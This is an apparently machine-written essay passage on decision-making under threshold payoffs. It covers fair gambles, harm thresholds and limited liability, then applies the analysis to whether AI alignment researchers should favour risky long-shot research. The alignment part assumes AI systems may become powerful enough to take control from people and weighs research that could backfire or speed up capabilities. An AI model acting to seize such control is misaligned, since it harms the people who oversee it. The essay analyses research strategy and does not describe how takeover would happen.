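If results and the threshold remain correlated, the correlation can reverse the effect of spread. Suppose a team's result is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and the threshold is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. If the two are independent, the team succeeds 18.6% of the time, and widening the results to a standard deviation of 30 raises this to 21.2%. With a correlation of 0.8, the team succeeds only 6.8% of the time, and the same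 widening lowers this to 4.8%, because the gap between result and threshold then varies less and the result exceeds the threshold less often. With a correlation of −0.8, the original plan succeeds 24.2% of the time. A team that expects to fall short therefore benefits from plans that do well when the threshold happens to be low.

Rivals often set the threshold. *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* gives the example of a new product, where the target may be the best competing product. If rivals can gamble too, the threshold depends on what they expect the team to do. Suppose two teams have 60 points each and the higher result wins. A team that predictably kept its 60 would lose 98% of the time to a rival that took a fair gamble on 61 or 0. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) study contests in which players choose both their effort and any fair gamble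 to add to it, and find that no player's result is predictable in equilibrium.

In the two-team example, there is an equilibrium in which each team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 120. The rival's result is the threshold a team must beat, so each team is risk-neutral within that range and has no reason to change its gamble. With ten teams and one winner, the best result among a team's nine rivals is spread evenly between 0 and 600. For this to happen, each team must take such long shots that it scores less than 1.2 points half the time.

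Contestants may also be able to choose how closely their results follow everyone else's. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that a contestant should increase her variability and reduce her correlation with the others when fewer than half of the contestants can win, and do the reverse when more than half can.

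## What changes when some failures are worse than others

A contestant who gets nothing unless she wins has no reason to care how badly she loses. Few goals are like that, since a half-finished project may still be useful and a failed one may leave people worse off than if nobody had tried. The case for a fair gamble doesn't require the payoff below the threshold to be flat, so the common objection that near misses have some value is weaker than it looks.

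### Partial credit

Suppose the team gets 1 for reaching 100 and also a small amount b for every point it ends with. This adds a straight line to its step payoff. For any payoff function g and any line a + bx,

E[g(X) + a + bX] = E[g(X)] + a + bE[X],

as long as the averages are finite. Two gambles with the same average gain the same amount from the line, so the gap between them doesn't change. If b is 0.005, keeping 60 points is worth 0.3 and the gamble on 100 or 0 is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The gamble is still better by 0.6, just as it was when near misses were worth nothing. The team loses credit for 60 points with probability 0.4 and gains credit for 40 points with probability 0.6, and these cancel out.

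Partial credit may instead replace some of the reward for success, as it did when unspent points had another use. This reduces the gamble's advantage, but the gamble is still better as long as the point that reaches the threshold is worth more than any other point.

### The price of a lower average

A straight line does affect the choice between gambles with different averages, because each extra point of average adds b to the expected payoff. Selley, in *Specification of Firm Level Risk Behavior Models*, considers a farmer who values income plus a fixed bonus for reaching a target. The expected payoff is the average income plus the bonus times the chance of reaching the target, so the farmer needs to know only the average income and that chance for each plan. If raising the chance from 90% to 95% lowers average income by $1,500, doing so is worthwhile only if reaching the target is worth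 more than $30,000 to the farmer. *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility* (2008) shows more generally that adding weights for the overall chances of success and failure to an expected payoff is equivalent to using a payoff function with a jump.

With a pure step payoff, any chance of success was better than a safe plan with none. With credit of b per point on top of the 1 for success, a gamble that ends at 100 with probability p and at 0 otherwise is worth p(1 + 100b), and keeping 60 points is worth 60b. The gamble is therefore better only if

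p > 60b / (1 + 100b).

| Value of each point | Chance of success the gamble must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 5.5% |
| 0.005 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 55% |

A fair gamble offers a 60% chance, and the required chance never reaches that level. Partial credit of this kind can therefore rule out a long shot at bad odds, but not the fair gamble.

### When larger shortfalls cost more and more

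The case for gambling weakens if the payoff falls ever more steeply as results get worse. A model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, used to study managers, weights each shortfall by

(t − x)^α.

If α is 0, every shortfall counts equally, as with a step payoff. If α is 1, the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, and if α is 2, doubling the shortfall quadruples the penalty. The payoff below the target is convex when α is between 0 and 1, and concave when α is above 1.

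Suppose α is 2, reaching 100 is worth 1, and ending at 0 gives a loss of k. Ending at 50 then gives a loss of a quarter of k, and keeping 60 points gives a loss of 0.16k. The gamble on 100 or 0 is worth 0.6 − 0.4k, so it is better than keeping the points if k is below 2.5. But the team may do better still with a gamble that holds some points back. If k is at least 1, the concave envelope follows the payoff curve up to 100 − 100/√k, which is the number of points to hold back in such a gamble, and then runs in a straight line to the threshold.

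| Cost of ending at 0 (k) | Best fair gamble from 60 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100 or 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 100 or 29 | 43% |
| 4 | 100 or 50 | 20% |
| 6.25 or more | none | 0 |

Rising penalties first make the gamble smaller and only later remove it. They can also make a team more cautious when it is further behind. For example, if k is 4, a team with 60 points should gamble, but a team with 40 should not.

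Laughhunn and colleagues estimated α for 224 managers from hypothetical choices, such as one between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. When the losses could not ruin the firm, 71% of the managers were risk-seeking below the target. About a quarter had an α below 0.25, which makes the penalty for falling short close to a step function.

Laughhunn and colleagues gave 75 of the managers additional choices in which a loss of $20 million might bankrupt the firm. Forty-eight of the 75 (64%) were risk-averse when ruin was possible, but 34 of the same 75 had been risk-averse without it, so the abstract overstates the change when it says that 64% switched to risk aversion. The choices involving ruin also had larger stakes, which might explain some of the shift, but in another group, raising the stakes tenfold without any threat of ruin made no clear difference.

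Investors' best strategies also depend on whether they care more about missing a target at all or about the size of the shortfall. *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion* finds that those who care mainly about missing the target insure fully against it at intermediate levels of wealth but gamble at other levels. Those who care more about size behave quite differently.

### A second threshold, for harm

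Sometimes the extra harm begins at a particular level. A firm may survive a bad year but not a missed payroll. Suppose success is worth 1, and the team does harm worth D if it ends below 20 points. It can take a fair gamble that leaves it with either 100 points or 0, or a narrower one that leaves it with either 100 or 20.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
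| Keep 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 or 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4D |

The wider gamble is better than the narrower one only if D is below 0.25, but it is better than keeping the 60 points if D is below 1.5. A person who compares it only with the safe plan could therefore choose it when the harm D is 1 and overlook the narrower gamble, which is much better.

Two plans can be compared by dividing the extra chance of success by the extra chance of harm. Here this gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the riskier plan is better only if D is less than 0.25. When the harm is very large, even a small chance of it matters. If D is 50, raising the chance of harm by 1 percentage point cancels out a 50-point increase in the chance of success.

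The limit of 0.25 doesn't depend on the team having exactly 60 points. Staying above 20 instead of falling to 0 saves D, or D/20 for each point held back. Those points could instead buy success at a rate of 1/80 each, since a gamble from 20 to 100 has 80 points to cover. Holding them back is better when D/20 is greater than 1/80. For a harm threshold H and a success threshold t, the wider gamble is better only if

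D < H / (t − H).

If harm begins below 50 instead of below 20, the limit rises to 1. Protecting 50 points leaves the team only 10 to gamble with, which cuts its chance of success to 20%, so the harm must be larger to justify protecting them.

The harm might be an unpaid debt to lenders, the loss of all later attempts, or the damage from alignment research that backfires. The calculation is the same in each case, provided D includes the whole loss.

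Few teams can choose exactly how bad their failures are. When results are normally distributed, the best spread depends on which threshold is closer to the mean. The next table gives the expected payoff for such results when reaching 100 adds 1 and ending below 20 subtracts 2.

| Average result | No spread | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.35 |
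| 70 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The team should avoid risk when its average is 50, take a moderate amount at 70 and take the most at 90. If only the threshold at 100 mattered, the team would choose the widest spread in every row.

A 2003 model by the biologist T. A. Hurly predicts the same pattern for animals that, like the bird above, need one energy reserve to survive and a larger one to breed. Klassen (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Rufous Hummingbirds (Selasphorus rufus)*, tested the model by offering 20 wild birds artificial flowers with the same average amount of nectar but different variability. As the model predicts, birds on a low average preferred the constant flowers, and birds on a higher average preferred the moderately variable ones. But when Klassen made one of the variable flower types more or less variable, the birds on the higher average switched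 to the constant flowers, which the model does not predict. Klassen suggests that the birds were being cautious in an unfamiliar setting. The test was also loose, because nobody knew the birds' two thresholds.

### When success has degrees

Results above the threshold may also differ in value. With a kinked payoff, the team should aim as high as it can, but many goals combine a step with a slope. Suppose reaching 100 is worth 1 and each further point adds b. From 60 points, a fair gamble on h or 0 is then worth

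60b + 60(1 − 100b)/h.

If b is below 0.01, this falls as h rises, so the team should aim for exactly 100. If b is above 0.01, it should aim as high as possible. The cutoff is the average value per point of the first 100 points. For example, aiming for 100 is worth 0.6, while aiming for 200 is worth 0.45 if b is 0.005 and 0.9 if b is 0.02.

If points past the threshold have diminishing returns, the team should aim only a little past it. Suppose the excess adds 0.1 times its square root to the payoff. A team with 60 points then does best with a gamble that has a 51% chance of reaching about 117. A team with more than 117 points should refuse every fair gamble.

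Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, proved that close to a jump, the curves on either side hardly matter. As with a pure step, a gamble between 90 and 110 is better than receiving its average for certain if that average is 98, and worse if it is 102. This holds even when values vary with the size of the success or failure, as long as they vary little between 90 and 110 compared with the jump.

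When the payoff doesn't jump at the threshold, the shape of its curve matters more. Alaoui and Penta discuss a model by the economists Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray in which parents value their child's wealth and any excess over an aspiration, both with diminishing returns. Suppose wealth x is worth its square root, plus twice the square root of any excess over 100. A parent who expects the child to have 90 gains from an even gamble on 60 or 120, which raises the expected payoff from 9.5 to 13.8. A parent who expects 10 would lose from a fair gamble on 120 or 0, which lowers it from 3.2 to 1.7. People furthest from their aspirations may therefore have the least reason to gamble on reaching them.

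### When other people bear the loss

The person choosing a gamble may have a step payoff while other people have a slope or a cliff. In the example with two thresholds, suppose the harm falls on others and D is 1. The team prefers the gamble on 100 or 0 because it raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. For everyone combined, that gamble is worth 0.2 and the narrower one is worth 0.5. The team's reasoning is correct for its own payoff, but it is not a reason for everyone else to accept the gamble.

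Limited liability, which means a firm's owners aren't personally liable for debts the firm can't pay, creates the same conflict. Jensen and Meckling point out that it shifts risk to lenders without removing it, and that owners can gain from a gamble even when it lowers the firm's total value. Suppose a firm owes $50 million. A safe project returns $60 million for certain, and a risky one returns $120 million with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

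| Average received, in $ millions | Safe project | Risky project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 | 28 | +18 |
| Lenders | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Total | 60 | 48 | −12 |

The owner's gain equals the lenders' loss minus the fall in total value. If the owner had to repay the whole debt personally, the risky project would be worth 28 − 30 = −2 to her, and she would choose the safe one.

Ignoring interest, lenders who foresee the gamble will pay only $20 million for the promise of $50 million. The owner then gets $48 million from the loan and the project, instead of the $60 million she could get if the lenders trusted her to choose the safe project. She bears the $12 million loss herself, so she would pay up to that amount for a way to commit credibly to the safe project. Loan contracts can restrict what a firm does, but Jensen and Meckling argue that protecting lenders completely would require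 rules so detailed that the lenders would almost have to run the firm.

Customers can face a similar risk. Jensen and Meckling mention computer buyers, who lose support for their machines if the manufacturer fails. Buyers can at least pay less for a computer from a shaky firm. People who have no dealings with the firm can't charge it for the risk, so the owner has no financial reason to consider them unless the law or a regulator gives her one.

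A fine for ending below 20 points may not deter the team, because a team that ends at 0 has nothing left to pay it with. A bonus for ending at 20 or above avoids this problem, and any bonus greater than 0.25 makes the narrower gamble the team's best choice. *Risking Other People's Money* (DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, 2014) models managers who can secretly take on a risk of disaster, and likewise finds that a large bonus for survival can reduce this risk. But if performance is weak enough, the manager loses any chance of the bonus and takes the risk again.

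The team's bonus also protects less well when the team is weak. With 10 points and a bonus of 0.3, the team's best fair gamble leaves it with either 20 points or 0. It gives up on reaching 100 and tries to earn the bonus, but half the time it ends at 0 and does the harm the bonus was meant to prevent.

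## Judging the argument for risky alignment research

Some pessimists about AI alignment think their field is like the team with 60 points, making steady progress towards a total that won't be enough. The argument for riskier research has three steps.

1. Alignment must be good enough by the time AI systems are powerful enough to take control from people. If it isn't, a near miss is as bad as a wide one.
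2. Mainstream work, which improves alignment in small and fairly predictable steps, will fall short.
3. Some approaches would be good enough if they worked, although each will probably fail. Researchers should switch to those.

If all three steps are true and the failures do no extra harm, the conclusion follows, because any chance of success is better than none. The argument supports an approach that will probably fail only if its success would be enough to reach the threshold, so it doesn't favour strange ideas in general. An approach that will probably work but leaves the hardest problems unsolved only adds more safe progress.

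### What the pessimists say

Several well-known statements come close to this argument without quite making it. *The Problem*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the first two steps. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The document calls the odds of aligning a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at everything) "extraordinarily low" if developers build one within a decade. Engineers normally get AI systems to work by letting them fail and trying again. MIRI argues that many alignment problems won't appear until systems are too powerful for that, so developers must solve them on the first critical try. However, it concludes that governments should halt development, not that researchers should take bigger risks.

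MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a half-joking post on 1 April 2022 about helping humanity to die with dignity. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, summarises the post's serious claims, which are that humanity is very likely doomed, that nobody has a plan for alignment that could plausibly work, and that people should try to raise the log-odds of survival. Yudkowsky uses log-odds partly for motivation. If survival is very unlikely, doubling its chance still leaves it at about 0%, but the doubling is a visible step on the log-odds scale.

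Log-odds also help people with different outlooks compare projects. A pessimist and an optimist may disagree about how many percentage points a result adds to the chance of survival but agree that it doubles the odds. If the threshold is logistic, each point of progress adds the same amount to the log-odds for both.

Measuring survival in log-odds does not favour risk. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so ranking plans by the log-odds of their overall chance of survival gives the same order as ranking them by the chance itself. Averaging log-odds over a gamble's possible results can give a different order, and it penalises risk when the probabilities are low. Suppose one plan makes the chance of survival 1%, and another makes it 0.2% or 2% with equal probability. The second plan is better, since its overall chance is 1.1%. But its average log-odds correspond to a 0.64% chance,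 so someone who maximised average log-odds would choose the first. They would also refuse any gamble that might leave no chance of survival, because the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to the gloomy framing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player's outs are the draws that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind should plan for one of those draws, even an unlikely one, instead of trying to limit the damage. A team with a step payoff reasons the same way. But the post warns against betting everything on one clever scheme, and says people who know of no outs should look for some.

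The post also defends working on one necessary part of a solution even if the other parts will probably fail. Suppose survival requires three independent things to go right, each with a 20% chance. The overall chance is 0.8%, and raising one of the three to 40% doubles it. A gamble that is equally likely to raise that one to 60% or leave it at 20% gives the same overall chance on average. Someone who is indifferent to risk can therefore still have reason to work on an unlikely plan.

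*Playing in the dark*, an essay on how to make AI go well, comes closer to recommending long shots. It compares shaping history to playing a single hand of poker, where luck outweighs skill over fewer than about 100,000 hands. Because nobody can tell which work is helping, it recommends a wide portfolio, like a venture capitalist's, that includes some ideas that sound wrong. This argument depends on our not knowing which ideas are good. It doesn't require a threshold, and it supports trying varied ideas more than it supports favoring unlikely ones.

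### Ten teams

Suppose that ten teams work on alignment and the field needs 100 points in total. Each team can do safe work, which adds 6 points for certain, or try a long shot, which adds 100 points with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Ten safe teams reach 60 points and never succeed. If all ten try independent long shots, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

A long shot averages only 5 points, so the teams gain from the wider spread of outcomes despite the lower average. Their total averages 50 points, so by Markov's inequality their chance of reaching the threshold is at most 0.5. The actual chance is lower because more than one long shot sometimes succeeds.

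The field can switch to long shots one team at a time, and each switch helps because safe points are worthless here unless they add up to 100. One long shot gives a 5% chance of success, five give 23% and ten give 40%, although the tenth adds only 3.2 percentage points.

Giving some credit for near misses makes little difference. Switching lowers average progress by 10 points and raises the chance of success by 0.40, so it is worthwhile unless each point is worth more than 0.04 of a success. At that rate, 25 points of partial progress would be worth as much as success.

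The 5% matters much more. If each long shot has only a 1% chance, at least one of ten succeeds 9.6% of the time, and at 0.1% that falls to 1%. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives a reason to expect low figures. It treats future systems as largely scaled-up versions of current models, and argues that a safety approach probably won't work on them if it shows no sign of working now. Many long shots are long shots because they show no such sign. Even a 0.1% chance is better than none, but a pessimist who relies on such small chances has to be extremely sure that safe work will fail.

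### Long shots that depend on the same idea

Now suppose that all ten long shots rest on one premise, such as a theory of how advanced systems form goals. The premise is true with probability 0.1, and if it is true, each long shot works half the time. Each still has a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one works is

0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) = 0.10.

The first four teams provide nearly all of this, with a chance of 9.4%. If the ten teams instead split evenly among five unrelated premises of the same kind, the chance rises to 32%.

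Funders and researchers usually decide about one more team, not the whole field. If nine teams already share a premise, a tenth that shares it adds about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, while a tenth with an unrelated idea that has a 5% chance of working adds 4.5 points. A researcher who wants to take a useful risk should therefore find out what other teams are assuming.

A plan that needs several lucky assumptions has even worse odds. If the ten long shots also need a second, unrelated premise with a 10% chance of being true, their chance of success drops from 10% to 1%. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person can bet on a convenient assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. That limit doesn't follow from the mathematics, but the probabilities do have to be multiplied, and someone who adopts a new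 hopeful assumption after each setback may not be doing that.

The ten teams should diversify because one success is enough and different ideas are less likely to fail together. Investors diversify mainly to reduce variance, and many would accept a lower average return in exchange. They are a weak analogy for research bets, because somebody who cares only whether a catastrophe happens has no use for lower variance as such.

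Merging teams is better if the returns to added effort increase strongly enough. This could happen if an alignment method is useless until it is mature and a single team can't get it that far. But a field with many people already working on its favourite idea has probably used up most of those increasing returns.

### How sure is it that mainstream work will fail?

The second step of the argument needs near-certainty. Suppose the field needs 100 points with probability 1 − s, and 60 or fewer with probability s. Safe work then succeeds with probability s. Independent long shots still succeed 40% of the time, so switching every team to them is better than keeping every team on safe work only if s is below 0.40. If the long shots share a premise, s must be below 0.10. Someone who is 85% sure that safe work will fail therefore still has good reason to prefer it to ten versions of one long shot.

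The next table compares the plans under four beliefs about how many points the field needs. The last row uses the earlier example of a problem of unknown difficulty, where each doubling between 10 and 10,000 is equally likely to bring success.

| Points needed | Ten safe teams | Ten independent long shots | Ten long shots with one premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 0 | 40% | 10% |
| Bell-shaped around 100, standard deviation 20 | 2% | 24% | 10% |
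| Anywhere from 0 to 200 | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| Anywhere from 10 to 10,000, order of magnitude unknown | 26% | 14% | 6% |

The argument works in the first two rows, where the teams know roughly what they need and that 60 points is probably too little. It fails in the last two, although safe work probably fails there too. Pessimists therefore have to explain how they know the threshold lies just out of reach of mainstream work, which is a stronger claim than saying alignment is hard.

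For someone unsure whether the first or the third row is right, independent long shots are better if the first row has a probability above 12%. Long shots with a shared premise are better only if that probability is above 67%.

Often the best plan is mostly safe. Suppose the field needs 50 points with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Ten safe teams succeed 40% of the time, and so do ten teams trying independent long shots. But nine safe teams already reach 54 points, so the tenth can try a long shot without putting the lower target at risk. This raises the chance of success to 43%. If a second team switches too, the safe total falls to 48, below the lower target, and the chance of success drops to just under 10%.

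A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* notes that one of a player's outs in a game may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play is usually better than a desperate gamble. The same could be true of alignment. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align with methods that developers already have, and could then help with harder problems. Nobody knows how likely this is, but mainstream work directly prepares for it.

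People also use the all-or-nothing stakes to argue for caution. If a flawed method means catastrophe, developers should reject a method they are only fairly sure of and keep looking for a better one while they have time. This argument and the case for long shots both rest on the rule of choosing the plan with the highest chance of success. That rule favors caution when the field already has a good chance, and long shots when it has no chance without them.

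### When a long shot does harm

The ten long shots so far either succeeded or did nothing. Suppose that together they also carry a 10% chance of some harm worth D, on a scale where success is worth 1 more than ordinary failure. If the field needs exactly 100 points, independent long shots are worth trying only if

0.40 > 0.10 × D,

so the break-even value of D is 4. With a shared premise it is 1. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 200, the long shots are worse than safe work even when they do no harm.

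If ordinary failure already means human extinction, few outcomes are worse. One is a future with vast suffering, and a person who fears it might set D far above 4. A more common harm is a project that backfires and ruins other people's chances of success, for example by discrediting the field or by giving a reckless developer a useful technique. Someone certain that everyone else will fail counts this as no harm. The argument is dangerous in this respect, because it gives the people most confident in its second step the least reason to be careful.

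Suppose each long shot succeeds with probability 0.05 and backfires with some other probability, and that a single backfire causes catastrophe even if other teams succeed. The last column shows how likely the world must be to avoid catastrophe without any long shots for ten of them to do more harm than good.

| Chance that each long shot backfires | Success with ten long shots and no other hope | Largest chance from other sources that still justifies them |
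|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 2% | 33% | 65% |
| 5% | 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, ten long shots are too many even if there is no other way to succeed. Trying only four would raise the chance of success from 5% to 9%, because each extra attempt is more likely to ruin an earlier success than to add a new one.

The last column includes hopes that nobody has thought of yet. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* says that people working on AI risk, unlike card players, can never list their outs, and might destroy some they hadn't noticed. Another commenter worries that a hundred people who each play to their own outs would work at cross-purposes.

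The post says that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work and that its advice doesn't justify them. A commenter replies that causing huge damage is much easier than finding a solution, so even a few readers who take the wrong lesson could outweigh many who take the right one. For example, if a good plan adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and a destructive one removes 5, the post must inspire more than 50 good plans for each destructive one to do more good than harm. The author answers that people drawn to rash plans, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tend to execute them badly. This is only partly reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway was badly executed and still killed more than a dozen people.

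### When research also speeds up AI

Alignment research can also make AI systems more capable, which brings the deadline closer. A simple model treats this as a race between two thresholds. Suppose the field still needs a points of alignment, dangerous systems are c points of capability away, and the world gains r points of alignment for each point of capability. The field wins if r × c is at least a. A project that adds x points of alignment and y of capability changes this condition to

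r × (c − y) ≥ a − x.

The new condition is easier to meet if x is greater than r × y, and harder if x is smaller. So wherever the two thresholds are, a project helps only if it adds more alignment per point of capability than the world does on average. If r is 0.15, a project that adds 6 points of alignment and 30 points of capability helps, but one that adds 6 points of alignment and 50 points of capability hurts.

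A long-shot project may cause harm whether or not it succeeds. For example, building a more capable system to test an unusual safety idea speeds up AI even if the idea fails.

Randomness makes the standard stricter for a field that is behind. Suppose that a is 100, c is 400 and r is again 0.15, so the field expects to have 60 points when dangerous systems arrive. If its progress is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, its chance of success is 2.3%. Then somebody publishes a result worth 15 points of alignment and 100 of capability, which is exactly the usual ratio. The field now needs 85 more points and expects 45, so the gap is still 40, but there is less time left for unusually good progress to close it. If the variance shrinks in proportion to the remaining capability points, the standard deviation falls to about 17 and the chance of success to 1.0%. The result would have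 to add about 20 points of alignment to keep the chance of success at 2.3%.

A pessimist who relies on luck should therefore value time, because more time allows more chances for a lucky break. A long shot that uses up time is attractive only if its own chance of success makes up for the chances lost.

### Buying time instead

MIRI's proposed halt would change the problem by giving the field more time to work. If the ten teams had a second round, safe work in both rounds would bring them to 120 points and certain success, while ten independent long shots in each round would give them a 64% chance of success.

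The teams must choose their first round of work before they know whether the halt will happen. If they all play safe, their chance of success equals the chance of a halt. If they all try long shots, their chance of success is 40% without a halt and 64% with one. Playing safe is better if the halt is more than 53% likely.

They can do better with a mixture. Seven safe teams in the first round and ten in the second would reach 102 points, so three teams can try long shots in the first round without endangering the total. This plan is better than trying only long shots if the halt is more than 42% likely. A person who thinks a halt is very unlikely should still favour long shots, but also has to consider whether one more person working for a halt would help more than one more long shot. That depends on how much each person could change the odds, which can't be worked out from the 100-point threshold.

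### The facts in dispute

People who accept all these calculations can still disagree about risky research, because they differ on how likely mainstream work is to be enough and on what the long shots have in common. Much of that disagreement is about how much anyone can learn from today's AI systems.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* says that lessons from current models carry over to more powerful ones, so researchers can develop and test safety methods now. If that is true, they can test a long shot before committing to it fully. Suppose they can tell whether a long shot will work after spending half its cost. With the budget for ten complete attempts, the field could test 19 independent ideas, drop the failures early, and finish one that works, if any does. Its chance of success would rise from 40% to 62%. Useful tests would also help mainstream work, since developers could find and fix its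 failures before they became catastrophic.

MIRI thinks the most important problems won't show up in current systems. If so, tests would be falsely reassuring about both long shots and mainstream methods, and the field would have little more than one try. This supports the second step of the argument, but it makes the 5% in the example harder to defend, because a long shot would also have to work the first time.

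*Playing in the dark* goes further, claiming that short-term signals reveal almost nothing about long-term progress. It advises funders to commit for years, as venture funds do, rather than move money in response to noisy early results. If *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is right, this would waste money on ideas that have already failed their tests, but if *Playing in the dark* is right, dropping ideas early would discard some that would have worked.

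But if nobody can tell how alignment is going, nobody can be sure that mainstream work will fall short. *Playing in the dark* says that apparent failure is weak evidence. Someone who takes that seriously should be very uncertain about where the threshold lies, and in the rows of the table of beliefs where the threshold is very uncertain, ten safe teams do better than ten long shots. The same person would still have good reason to fund approaches that rest on different premises, including unpopular ones, because they might succeed where the others fail. That reason applies equally to safe and risky approaches.
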